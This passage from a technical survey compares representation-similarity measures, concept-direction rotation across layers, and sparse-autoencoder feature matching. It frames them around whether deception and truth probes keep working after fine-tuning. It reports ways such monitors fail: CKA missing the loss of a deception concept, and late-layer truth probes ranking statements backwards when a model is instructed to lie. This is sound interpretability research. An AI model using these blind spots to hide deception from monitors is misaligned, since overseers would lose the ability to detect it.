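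They tested this on a nine-layer image classifier, using its last-layer activations on 10,000 training images. They fitted a linear classifier to these activations, and it classified about 91% of the images correctly. Then they moved the activations for one class further from the rest, in a direction that crossed none of the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and modified activations fell almost to 0, although the same linear classifier was still over 90% accurate on both. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered CKA, but only at much greater distances.

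The eleven-dimensional example behaves in the same way. Suppose fine-tuning stretches the deception axis tenfold, so that its variance rises from 0.1 to 10, and changes nothing else. The original probe still ranks every reply in the same order. But CKA is now

(10 + 0.1 × 10) / (√10.01 × √(10 + 10²)) = 0.33,

and the Procrustes similarity is 0.77. Erasing the concept gave a CKA of 0.999, while making it stronger gives 0.33. Anyone who read CKA as the degree to which the concept had survived would get the two cases backwards.

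Davari and colleagues also trained their network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers, with a second objective that kept its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they pushed every pair of layers towards high similarity, and 85.4% after they pushed every pair towards low similarity. They also made the grid of scores resemble a carrot (85.7% accuracy) and a goblin (85.3%). These were deliberate manipulations of image networks, and the paper says that some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications. But the results show that CKA is weak evidence about a model whose training history is unknown. The paper also cites a case that arose without manipulation, in which a few dominant data points explained the high similarity that earlier work had found between the later layers of large networks.

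Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much of a layer they could delete before CKA and Procrustes distance detected the change. They removed principal components one by one from the last layer of BERT, an early language model with 768 coordinates per layer, starting with those of least variance. They counted a change as detectable when it exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. CKA passed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed its own threshold at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

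They then checked more generally whether models that scored as less similar also behaved less similarly. In each test they chose the most accurate model or layer as a reference and computed the rank correlation between distance from the reference and difference in accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models or layers by distance gives the same order as ranking them by difference in accuracy.

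| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start of pre-training, and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Random start of pre-training, and number of deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| Random seed of fine-tuning | Sentence pairs whose shared words suggest the wrong answer | 0.551 | 0.462 |
| Random seeds of both pre-training and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 |
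| Random seeds of both pre-training and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 |

The third row is closest to a developer's situation. All 100 models in that test came from one pre-trained BERT and did about equally well on ordinary data, but their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Both scores carried some information about these differences in accuracy, even though Ding and colleagues computed them on ordinary inputs. In the last two rows, the scores carried little or no such information. Procrustes distance did better than CKA in three of the five tests, which is some reason to prefer it but hardly enough to justify relying on it.

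### How many inputs the scores need

With too few inputs, unrelated layers look similar. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA between two matrices of independent random numbers, with N inputs and P₁ and P₂ coordinates:

CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √((P₁² + (N + 1)P₁)(P₂² + (N + 1)P₂)).

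For two layers of equal width P, this simplifies to P/(P + N + 1). With 4,096 coordinates, two layers of pure noise would score about 0.89 on 500 texts and 0.04 on 100,000. Real activations have most of their variance in far fewer dimensions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

The bias arises because each input's dot product with itself is always large, whatever the layer encodes. These products lie on the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and they make any two tables look alike. The usual correction leaves them out. Murphy and colleagues tested this correction by comparing two image networks with fMRI and MEG brain scans of people looking at the same images. They then shuffled the brain data so that each image was paired with the response to a different image, which should have removed any real agreement. Uncorrected CKA hardly changed for fMRI and didn't change at all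 for MEG. Corrected CKA was zero on the shuffled data. On correctly paired data, it was slightly positive for fMRI but still about zero for MEG, so the similarity in the uncorrected MEG score was spurious.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls the corrected version "unbiased CKA" and explains that a value near zero indicates no more agreement than chance. Some bias remains because the correction gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and of the terms in the denominator, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists for either CKA or the squared Procrustes distance.

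Procrustes distance also makes layers look closer than they are when there are few inputs, because a rotation in thousands of dimensions has millions of free parameters and can fit accidental patterns. Williams and colleagues found that the distance between convolutional layers of image networks was still rising at 10,000 images. Linear CKA may need fewer inputs to stabilise. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA scores between pairs of vision models were stable with 10,000 images, while a version of CKA that emphasises each image's nearest neighbours still varied somewhat more with 30,000.

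Xiong and colleagues propose to study a related quantity that avoids the ratio. Their centered kernel distance (CKD) is the ordinary distance between the two tables of dot products:

CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨H, H⟩ − 2⟨K, H⟩,

where K and H are the centred tables for the two systems, and ⟨K, H⟩ is the average product of their matching entries. CKA divides the last of these averages by the square root of the product of the other two, whereas CKD only adds and subtracts them. This makes an unbiased estimate possible. With M inputs and N sampled neurons from each system, the variance of the estimate is at most of the order of CKD² × ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 2/N. The number of inputs needed for a given accuracy therefore doesn't grow with the complexity of the inputs, which is good news for comparisons on natural language. The advice to sample about as many neurons as inputs matters mainly for brain recordings,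 because researchers can read every coordinate of a language model's layer.

CKD depends on the overall scale of the activations, which is awkward for language models because the residual stream vector gets longer with depth. The paper doesn't claim that CKD is a better measure than CKA or Procrustes distance. CKD also doesn't help with small concepts. When noise replaces the concept in the eleven-dimensional example, CKD² is only 0.1% of ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨H, H⟩, so even an unbiased estimate is insensitive to the change.

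### What an average over decoding tasks guarantees

One defense of these scores is that they are closely tied to what probes can read. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) made this connection exact in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Their method works with any target z that assigns one number to each input, such as +1 for deceptive replies and −1 for honest ones. It fits the best linear readout of z from each layer, with a penalty on large weights. The "decoding similarity" is the dot product of the two readouts' outputs across the inputs, which is large when those outputs are large and similar.

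For the penalty that corresponds to CKA, the readout's weights are proportional to Xᵀz, which is the difference-in-means direction when the labels are +1 and −1 and the activations are centred. Harvey and colleagues proved that CKA equals the decoding similarity averaged over random targets, with independent values for different inputs, and then normalised. So CKA measures how well the difference-in-means readouts of two layers agree, averaged over random labellings of the inputs.

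Procrustes distance gives a guarantee instead of an equality. Let P be the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised activations, and let E be the average squared difference between the two layers' decoded signals. If both layers have the same total size after normalisation, set to 1, then

P⁴/R ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R is the effective number of dimensions in which the two tables of dot products differ. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the decoded signals are close on average. The converse fails when R is large, because many small differences can add up to a large Procrustes distance while hardly affecting the average readout. In this sense Procrustes distance is the stricter test.

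This reply is weak because it relies on an average over every possible labelling of the inputs. Deception is only one of those labellings, and nearly all the others correspond to no concept. Averaging over random targets also gives most weight to high-variance directions, since those produce the strongest readouts. In the eleven-dimensional example, the two layers agree on nearly everything, with an average squared difference E of about 0.0002 on a scale that runs up to 2, but the updated layer has no signal on the target that records deception.

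Harvey and colleagues also give the highest and lowest decoding similarities possible for a single target. These are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KH + HK)/2, where K and H are the tables of dot products after normalisation. But the target with the lowest similarity may be as meaningless as a random one. Researchers who care about deception can do better by setting z to their deception labels and comparing the two layers' readouts of those labels. Harvey and colleagues suggest that a fixed target may be useful when researchers have a specific hypothesis. The comparison then tests whether the same inputs activate the concept in both layers, and it would reveal that noise had replaced the deception signal. However, it requires labelled examples, which whole-layer comparison was supposed to avoid. It would also miss the rotation in the second example, because it fits a new readout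 for each layer.

According to *Contravariance Theory*, if CKA is close enough to 1, a linear map can predict one layer's activations from the other's with little error. But a low CKA doesn't rule out such a map. The paper constructs pairs of layers where a linear map predicts the activations perfectly but CKA approaches zero. In the simple case of stretching the deception axis, a linear map recovers the original activations exactly, but CKA falls towards 0.03 as the stretch increases.

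### What the scores add for fine-tuned models

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) report a case where CKA missed changes that another method found. CLIP is a model that matches images with captions. They fine-tuned its image half to classify photographs, then compared the activations before and after using both CKA and a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. They used the autoencoder to measure what share of the original model's dictionary features were still active.

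Ordinary fine-tuning reduced CKA to 0.40 and the feature overlap to 0.19, both large changes. When fine-tuning included a penalty on the squared distance between each image's old and new activations, CKA was 1.00 to two decimal places, but the overlap was only 0.67. A third of the original features had dropped out, while the overall arrangement of the images hardly changed.

This doesn't prove that the model lost a third of its concepts. Their autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each image, so a tiny change in activation can push one feature below the cutoff and bring in another. But the model may still have lost concepts, because a CKA that rounds to 1.00 can be as low as 0.995. In the eleven-dimensional example, a score of 0.995 is compatible with completely losing a direction that has twice the deception axis's variance. CKA can't distinguish between these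 two explanations.

Other studies of fine-tuning measure change directly, without any alignment. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught language models new facts and tracked what happened to old ones. One experiment assigned 10,000 invented places to countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The researchers tracked layer 14 activations for real entities that weren't in the training data, and defined drift as 1 minus the average cosine between an entity's old and new activations. Drift rose to about 5% in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) for both kinds of name, then stayed there for random identifiers but climbed to about 11% for realistic names. Accuracy on known facts also fell more for realistic names, by 10.3 percentage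 points compared with 2.1 for random identifiers.

Since the two checkpoints belong to one training run, a comparison without alignment is reasonable, and unlike CKA it responds to shifts and rotations. But a drift of 5% could mean that all the entities moved together as a block, or that they moved relative to each other. These have very different consequences for a monitor. We can separate them with the quantities already defined. Let X and X′ be the centred activations of n inputs before and after the update, δ the change in their average, and d the Procrustes distance between X and X′ without rescaling. Then

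total squared change = n‖δ‖² + (‖X′ − X‖² − d²) + d².

The term n‖δ‖² measures how far all the points moved together, which a new cutoff is enough to fix. The bracketed term measures the part of the remaining change that a rotation or reflection can undo. That part can ruin a fixed probe without removing any information. The remainder, d², measures rearrangement, which includes both stretching and loss of information. The split is only as accurate as the estimate of the rotation. With few inputs, a flexible rotation will absorb some of the rearrangement, so researchers should fit Q on one set of texts and compute the last two terms on another, using ‖X − X′Q‖² for d².

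Applying this to the experiment on invented places would show whether the 5% drift common to both kinds of name was mostly a shared shift, as one might expect when a model learns a new question format. It would also show whether the further rise to 11% was rearrangement. The researchers' explanation suggests it was, since they attribute the forgetting to new facts interfering with similar old ones. The cosine alone can't distinguish a shared shift from rearrangement.

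## How concept directions turn from layer to layer

To measure how far a concept direction turns between two layers, researchers run contrasting texts through the model, compute the difference in mean activations separately at every layer, and take the cosine between the results at the two layers. This works because the layers of one model share coordinates. Whole-layer scores such as CKA can't show the turn because they don't change when activations rotate.

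The estimates at different layers share only the texts. A "rotating" direction in a paper therefore means that separate measurements at successive layers point different ways, not that anyone has followed a single object across layers.

### Turning in 29 models

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports these measurements for 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. It covers 17 concepts, including deception, authorization and urgency, with about 250 pairs of passages for each. Language models wrote the passages, and Henry recorded the residual stream at the last token.

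To decide which layers to compare, Henry scored how well each layer separates the two groups by dividing the distance between their averages by the typical spread within them. This score rises and falls with depth, so he cut each model at the low points to give every region one peak, around which the concept forms. The method comes from his earlier paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026). On average, a concept had 2.21 regions per model.

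The average cosine between a concept's directions in the first and last layers of a region was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Of the 493 combinations of concept and model, 91.5% had a cosine below 0.5 and 15.4% had one below 0.1. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B.

Noise also lowers cosines, so Henry split each concept's passages in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970. This noise ceiling is far above 0.285, but Henry measured it at the peaks, where estimates are most reliable, and estimates from a region's first layer are noisier. If a direction doesn't turn at all, the expected cosine between two layers is roughly the square root of the product of their ceilings. With a ceiling of 0.97 at the last layer, the first layer's ceiling would have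 to be about 0.08 to produce a cosine of 0.285. A ceiling that low is implausible for most regions, but less so for those that begin at the model's first layer, where the two groups may hardly differ. Every concept has one such region because the regions cover the whole model.

In an eighth model, gemma-2-2b, the halves agreed at only 0.760. Henry cites an estimate that this model needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction, so gemma-2-2b's low cosines are hard to interpret.

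The average of 0.285 also depends on where Henry drew the boundaries. Wider regions had lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53), so dividing the same models into narrower regions would raise the average. The sharpest turn between neighbouring layers is better evidence, because it hardly depends on a region's width. Its cosine averaged 0.62, which is a turn of about 52 degrees in a single layer.

Henry took the absolute value of every cosine, so a complete reversal counts as no change. He reasons that the sign depends only on which group one labels positive. But those labels stay the same at every layer, so a change of sign between layers would be real. It would be the worst change for a deception monitor, because a fixed probe would then rank honest replies above deceptive ones.

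When human raters checked a sample of the passages, only about 63% of their ratings for deception were favourable, because the contrasting passages were often openly honest rather than just free of deception. The deception direction therefore runs from honesty to deception, and it may change across layers differently from a direction for the presence of deception alone.

### Whether a direction settles

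The first version of Henry's paper, from May 2026, said that a concept direction stays stable once its region ends. The second version, from August, withdraws that claim. It measures only the step from a region's last layer to the next layer. In the 598 regions that end before the model's final layer, the average cosine across that step is 0.828, so directions typically turn by about 34 degrees. The other 493 regions end at the final layer, so the calculation compares that layer with itself and returns exactly 1. Including them would raise the average to 0.906. Henry didn't measure how much further directions turn before the output.

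Henry also tested whether the difference between the groups at the final layer depends on the direction. At the layer just after a region, he removed the direction u, scaled to length 1, from every activation h:

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

This reduced the separation at the final layer by an average of 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for random directions. In all 472 combinations tested, removing the concept direction had a larger effect than removing any of ten random ones. Random directions are an easy comparison, since in thousands of dimensions they overlap very little with anything. Henry also left out 21 combinations, mostly from GPT-2 models, in which removing the concept direction had not reduced the separation. The result is still good evidence that much of the final separation depends on this component. It doesn't show that the model's replies depend on it, because Henry measured only activations.

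The first version also claimed that the layer just after a region is a particularly good place to take a probe. Removing the direction there did reduce the final separation more than removing it at the peak in 341 of 493 combinations. But that layer is never earlier than the peak, and a later removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the difference. Henry's original control removed the direction at another layer of supposedly similar depth, and removal at the chosen layers had a larger effect 94.5% of the time. That comparison was unfair because it used an average of 2.57 chosen layers but only one control layer, which was usually shallower. Henry withdrew the claim after matching the number and depth of the layers, because the chosen layers then had the larger effect in 263 of 493 comparisons (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). Later layers do better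 on this measure, but the layer where a region ends has no special advantage.

### A low cosine without any loss

A direction can turn by 73 degrees without the model losing anything. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the difference in means at a later layer is the earlier difference plus whatever the layers in between contributed:

v(late) = v(early) + w.

Suppose w is at right angles to v(early) and three times as long. Then

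cos = 1 / √(1² + 3²) = 0.32.

The direction has turned by 72 degrees, but its component along v(early) is the same size as before. A fixed probe along v(early) therefore measures the same gap between the two groups and still works, unless the groups have spread out or shifted along that direction.

The share of the original gap that a fixed probe along v(early) still finds is

share kept = v(early) · v(late) / ‖v(early)‖² = cos × ‖v(late)‖ / ‖v(early)‖.

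The same cosine is compatible with very different values of this share:

| What the later layers did | Cosine | Length of new difference (old = 1) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a component three times as long | 0.32 | 3.16 | 100% |
| Halved the original and added a component 1.5 times as long as it had been | 0.32 | 1.58 | 50% |
| Rotated the difference without changing its length | 0.32 | 1.00 | 32% |

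Henry scaled every difference to length 1 before comparing layers, so his cosines don't show which of these cases occurred. Later layers could produce the average cosine of 0.285 by adding an orthogonal component 3.4 times as long as the original, without removing anything. However, most transformers rescale the stream at the input to each layer, so a component that stays the same size has less influence on later layers as the rest of the stream grows.

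In small trained models, concept directions seem to turn mostly with the rest of the activations in the earlier layers, while the late layers also add new content. In the 12-layer models of *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, one rotation, fitted to ordinary token activations rather than to the concepts, accurately predicted how the concepts moved between the earlier layers (R² = 0.93). In the late layers, where the model's answer emerges, the best rotation explained only 38% of the change. The stream became 1.74 times as long, and 64% of the result was new content that no rotation of the earlier activations could have produced.

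Layers can also partly cancel what earlier layers added. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference in means into contributions from attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. In Qwen3-8B, the typical MLP contribution at blocks 8 to 21 pointed against the current concept direction. At block 10, it removed about a tenth of the current difference. By layer 18, the accumulated attention and MLP contributions had a cosine below −0.7, meaning they pointed in largely opposite directions.

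This cancellation wasn't specific to the concepts. The MLPs shrank the subject matter shared by both groups at about the same rate, and when the researchers nudged activations at block 10, the MLP damped random directions more than concept directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a similar effect for single tokens in a Llama model, where some layers' contributions point partly against those of the layer before. The cosines between these contributions are mostly between −0.15 and −0.25, compared with an average of about zero for unrelated tokens. We therefore can't assume that an early component persists just because later layers only add to the stream. Researchers should report the share of the component that remains as well as the cosine.

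### Relations between directions at the same layer

If all of a layer's activations rotate together, every concept direction rotates with them, and the cosine between any two directions at that layer stays the same, because (Ra) · (Rb) = a · b for any rotation R. Comparing concept directions with each other within a layer can therefore distinguish a rotation of all the activations from a change in one concept.

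How fast a concept direction turns from layer to layer depends partly on how researchers obtain it. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used nine methods to find directions for risk-taking in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some methods used instructions to take risks in a game or the model's own choices in it, and others used descriptions of thrill-seeking people or broad personality profiles. The absolute cosine between a direction and its version two layers away was about 0.5, and at eight layers apart it was close to chance. The exception was a direction obtained from the model's own replies while it played a risk-seeking character, which still had an absolute cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers apart.

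The relations between directions within each layer were much steadier. Directions derived from the model's own choices changed how it played, while those derived from personality descriptions changed how it answered questionnaires about itself. The two kinds were nearly orthogonal at every depth tested. The types of method used to find a pair of directions explained 60% of the variation in cosines, compared with 4.5% for depth and 0.6% for the model. The pattern of which types resembled each other persisted across depth, although directions from similar methods became more alike over roughly the first half of the model, then levelled off.

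Kocielnik and colleagues recommend computing the cosine at each layer and averaging the cosines, instead of averaging each vector over the layers and then taking one cosine. The two methods' results differed about eightfold. They explain that averaging nearly orthogonal vectors destroys the relationship, but this can't fully explain the difference. Suppose two unit vectors have a cosine of c at each of L layers, and vectors from different layers are orthogonal. Each averaged vector then has length 1/√L, and their dot product is c/L, so their cosine is still c.

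The signs of the cosines may explain some of the gap. The study averaged absolute cosines, which can't cancel, whereas averaging the vectors lets positive and negative relations at different layers cancel. Same-layer cosines are still the better choice because a shared rotation doesn't change them, but reporting their signs would show whether a relation reverses.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. They computed the direction from false to true separately for each instruction. The two directions were roughly parallel once the model separated true statements from false ones, but over the following layers they became orthogonal and then nearly opposite. The same happened when the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and in a task unrelated to truth,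 where it had to say whether an object was on the left or the right from another person's viewpoint.

A shared rotation can't produce this, because it would have kept the two directions parallel. At least one of them must have turned by about 90 degrees or more from its earlier position. If only the lying direction had reversed, Henry's absolute cosine between the early and late layers would have shown no change.

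One plausible explanation is that the late layers represent the answer the model is about to give. When the model lies, it answers "false" to true statements, so a researcher who sorts the activations by truth gets the answer direction reversed, as in Jayabahu's secret-bit game. Yang and colleagues also copied the average activations of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. This changed the answers and turned the direction, while copying the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the turn and the lie probably have a common cause, not that the turn causes the lie. A monitor that uses a truth probe trained on honest answers at a late layer could therefore rank statements backwards when the model lies, even if the same method works at a middle layer.

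### Whether stable relations are enough for identity

Separately trained models share no coordinates, but they can also be compared by how their concepts relate to one another. Scherbakov and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b using 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting and hiding an error. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of a pair, enough for directions from separate halves of the data to agree at 0.994–0.995. Within each model, the researchers computed the cosines between each concept's direction and the 1,035 others, then compared these profiles between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987, and 90% of concepts scored above about 0.967. The concepts with the lowest correlations were procedural, such as "exact closed-form solution" at 0.868.

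Unlike CKA, this method gives each concept its own score. If a layer no longer encoded a concept, the direction estimated for that concept would be mostly noise and its profile would no longer match.

Two models of the same width may have matching sets of concept directions, where the cosine between each pair of directions in one set exactly equals the cosine between the corresponding pair in the other. A single rotation or reflection then maps the first set onto the second. The concepts are therefore the same after alignment, though a probe transferred without alignment could still fail.

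But relations alone aren't enough to identify each concept. If we reverse all 1,036 directions, so that each concept changes places with its opposite, every cosine stays the same. Labels prevent this mistake, but similar concepts are harder to tell apart. "Agreeableness" and "consensus" both belong to a tight group of concepts about cooperation, so they probably have similar profiles, and confusing them might lower the correlation only slightly. A stricter test would check, for each concept in one model, whether the closest of the 1,036 profiles in the other model belongs to the same concept.

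Some of the agreement may also come from the texts, since all three models were given the same stories. A classifier using only word counts could distinguish the two sides of a typical pair with an AUC of 0.986. When the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words in each of ten pairs, eight of the ten directions kept a cosine of 0.94–0.98 with the original, so a few obvious keywords are not the explanation, but vocabulary as a whole is harder to rule out. Computing the same table of similarities from word counts, without a language model, would show how much of the 0.987 comes from the stories.

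Concepts with matching relations can also differ in their effects. For each concept direction, Scherbakov and colleagues listed the 20 words whose probability it would raise most if it were fed directly into the model's output stage. They then compared the lists for the same concept in two models. On average, 2.8% of the words on either list appeared on both, compared with 0.1% for unrelated concepts. Concepts with more reproducible profiles didn't share more words. This is a crude measure of effect, because the lists include word fragments and several languages, and restricting them to English content words raised the overlap to 5.5%. When the researchers added the directions to the activations, all three models produced text that expressed the intended concepts, with similar average scores. The low overlap therefore doesn't prove that the concepts work differently in each model, but it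 does mean that a profile correlation of 0.987 can't replace testing what the direction does.

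## Matching dictionary features across layers

Difference-in-means directions cover only the concepts for which researchers have written contrasting texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from ordinary text without labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to test for. From one layer's activation x, it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where f lists the activations of thousands of features, σ sets all but the strongest of them to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Column i of W_dec is feature i's decoder vector.

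Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and the order of the features in each one is arbitrary, because reordering them doesn't change the reconstruction as long as each feature's encoder weights and decoder vector move together. Feature 3465 at layer 4 therefore need not correspond to feature 3465 at layer 5. Someone who finds a deception feature at layer 4 has to search layer 5's whole dictionary for a match, and first has to decide what counts as a match, which two papers from 2024 define differently.

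### Matching by direction

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired features whose weights were similar. Their method, SAE Match, needs no text. They applied it to Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, using published SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer.

In these SAEs, feature i stays at zero unless its activation exceeds a threshold θᵢ. Thresholds tend to rise with depth, as the residual stream vector gets longer. SAE Match first "folds" the thresholds into the weights: it divides feature i's encoder weights by θᵢ, multiplies its decoder vector dᵢ by θᵢ, and sets the threshold to 1. The SAE's output doesn't change, but the length of each decoder vector now reflects how strongly the feature has to fire. The method then looks for the permutation π that pairs every feature at layer A with exactly one at layer B and minimises

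Σᵢ ‖θᵢdᵢ − θ_π(i) d_π(i)‖².

This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms can solve. The full method also compares encoder weights, but comparing only decoder vectors worked about as well.

If the original decoder vectors have length 1, each term equals θᵢ² + θ_π(i)² − 2θᵢθ_π(i) cos(dᵢ, d_π(i)). Every feature appears in exactly one pair, so the squared thresholds add up to the same total for any permutation. The best permutation is therefore the one that maximises

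Σᵢ θᵢ θ_π(i) cos(dᵢ, d_π(i)).

Without folding, the matching would maximise the plain sum of cosines. Folding gives a pair of features with thresholds of 10 a hundred times the weight of a pair with thresholds of 1. Doubling every threshold at one layer wouldn't change which permutation is best, so for decoder vectors, folding can help only through differences in threshold between features at the same layer. Balagansky and colleagues instead attribute its benefit to the growth of activations with depth.

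A language model checked the matches by comparing the published descriptions of paired features and rating their meanings as the same, possibly similar or different. Folding improved the ratings, but almost no pairs before layer 10 had the same meaning. The dictionaries are probably the cause. On an average token, 141 features are active at layer 2 but only 59 at layer 3, so at least 82 of the 141 must have inactive partners. Choosing SAEs with more similar numbers of active features across layers let the matched features reconstruct the next layer better. From layer 10 on, the similarity between matched features declined gradually and remained noticeable for about five layers.

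They also tried to skip a layer. They encoded the activations at one layer, reordered the features by the permutation, decoded them with the next layer's dictionary, and passed the result on. After layer 10, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But reusing the previous layer's reconstruction without any matching worked as well in the later layers and better in the early ones, so the test mostly confirms that neighbouring layers have similar activations.

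### Matching by the inputs that activate a feature

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, briefly tried the cosine between decoder vectors and dropped it after unpromising early results. They worried that the organisation of the residual stream might change over several layers, so that features with the same meaning would point in different directions. Instead, they ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, which has 24,576 features per layer in their dictionaries, and compared when features at adjacent layers fired. Besides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, they used three measures based on whether each feature was active:

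- Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
- Necessity is the share of the later feature's firings on which the earlier one also fires.
- Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's firings on which the later one also fires.

Necessity and sufficiency can reveal relations other than identity. Suppose a feature for Baltic places fires on 1,000 tokens, and a feature for Estonia at the next layer fires only on 200 of them. Necessity is 1 because the earlier feature fires whenever the later one does. Sufficiency is 0.2 because the later feature fires on only a fifth of the earlier one's tokens, and Jaccard similarity is also 0.2. The later feature is a specialised version of the earlier one. Balcells and colleagues found a similar case, in which an Estonia feature at layer 2 almost never fired without two broader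 features at layer 1.

Some features persisted for several layers. One for panic and anxiety had a match at each successive layer from 0 to 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But with a minimum correlation of 0.95, more than half of the features at each layer had no match at the next, and in later layers the share rose to 80%. A lower minimum would leave fewer features unmatched.

They checked whether features without a partner were still in the model but missing from the next layer's dictionary. They took the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct, measured it along each unmatched feature's decoder vector, and found no sign of the missing features. However, this check assumes that a feature's direction stays the same across layers, which is the assumption they had wanted to avoid, so it would miss a feature whose direction had changed.

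The two papers also report opposite trends with depth. SAE Match found more persistence in the later layers of Gemma, while persistence measured by correlation was lower in the later layers of GPT-2. These results don't contradict each other, because the models, dictionaries and criteria all differ.

### Later matching methods

A permutation gives every feature a partner, even a feature that the layer has just created. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) instead matches each feature to the earlier feature with the highest cosine similarity, so several features can share a predecessor. The candidates come from the previous layer's residual stream and the outputs of the current layer's attention and MLP blocks. A feature has probably passed through unchanged if it closely matches one in the residual stream but none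 in the block outputs, and it is probably new if it matches only features in the block outputs.

These links were tested by removing the predecessor's contribution from the activations and checking whether the later feature stopped activating. When both the residual stream and a block contained a match, removing the closest residual-stream match deactivated the later feature more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. This is causal evidence that direction matching finds real predecessors, though it doesn't show that predecessor and successor represent the same concept.

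Cao, Do and Thai (2026) retested both methods against one of their own in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They describe each feature by the tokens that activate it most, weighted by how strongly they activate it. To compare features at two layers, they look up one layer's activations at both sets of tokens, which gives two weighted clouds of points, and measure how far they would have to move one cloud to turn it into the other. Features with different tokens can therefore match if those tokens have similar activations. A language model then judged 100 matches for each pair of layers, and the table shows the percentage it judged similar in meaning.

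| Where the dictionaries came from | Layers | SAE Match | Feature Flow | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 55.6 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 11 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 and 11 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP outputs | 12 and 13 | 17.2 | 20.4 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP outputs | 12 and 25 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 33.6 |
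| Gemma 2 2B, MLP outputs | 0 and 25 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 34.8 |

In GPT-2's residual stream, matching by direction does nearly as well as matching by inputs. The gap is large in Gemma, probably because the features there come from MLP outputs, which each block adds to the stream. Two blocks can respond to the same inputs but write in different directions. The original SAE Match results were for Gemma's residual stream, so the gap is not a failure to replicate them. The test may also favour matching by inputs, since the judge worked from captions based on the tokens that activate each feature.

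In GPT-2, matching features between distant layers by chaining matches between neighbouring layers was less accurate than matching them directly, although Laptev and colleagues recommend chaining. From layer 5 to layer 11, chained Feature Flow matches were right 7.8% of the time, compared with 20.0% for direct ones. Errors accumulate quickly along a chain. If each of six steps is independently right 66% of the time, only 8% of chains are right at every step.

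Cao and colleagues also substituted matched features into the model, but the prediction loss was almost the same for good and bad matches. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the loss was 3.775 with their method and 3.785 with a baseline, even though only 8.6% of the baseline's matches were judged similar.

### How many features could match at all

Two SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different features, so match rates between layers need to be compared with the match rate between SAEs trained on a single layer. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. On average, a feature had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other SAEs, though most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. If 60% of features had a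 match at the next layer by the same test, that would be about 80% of the rate expected if the layer hadn't changed.

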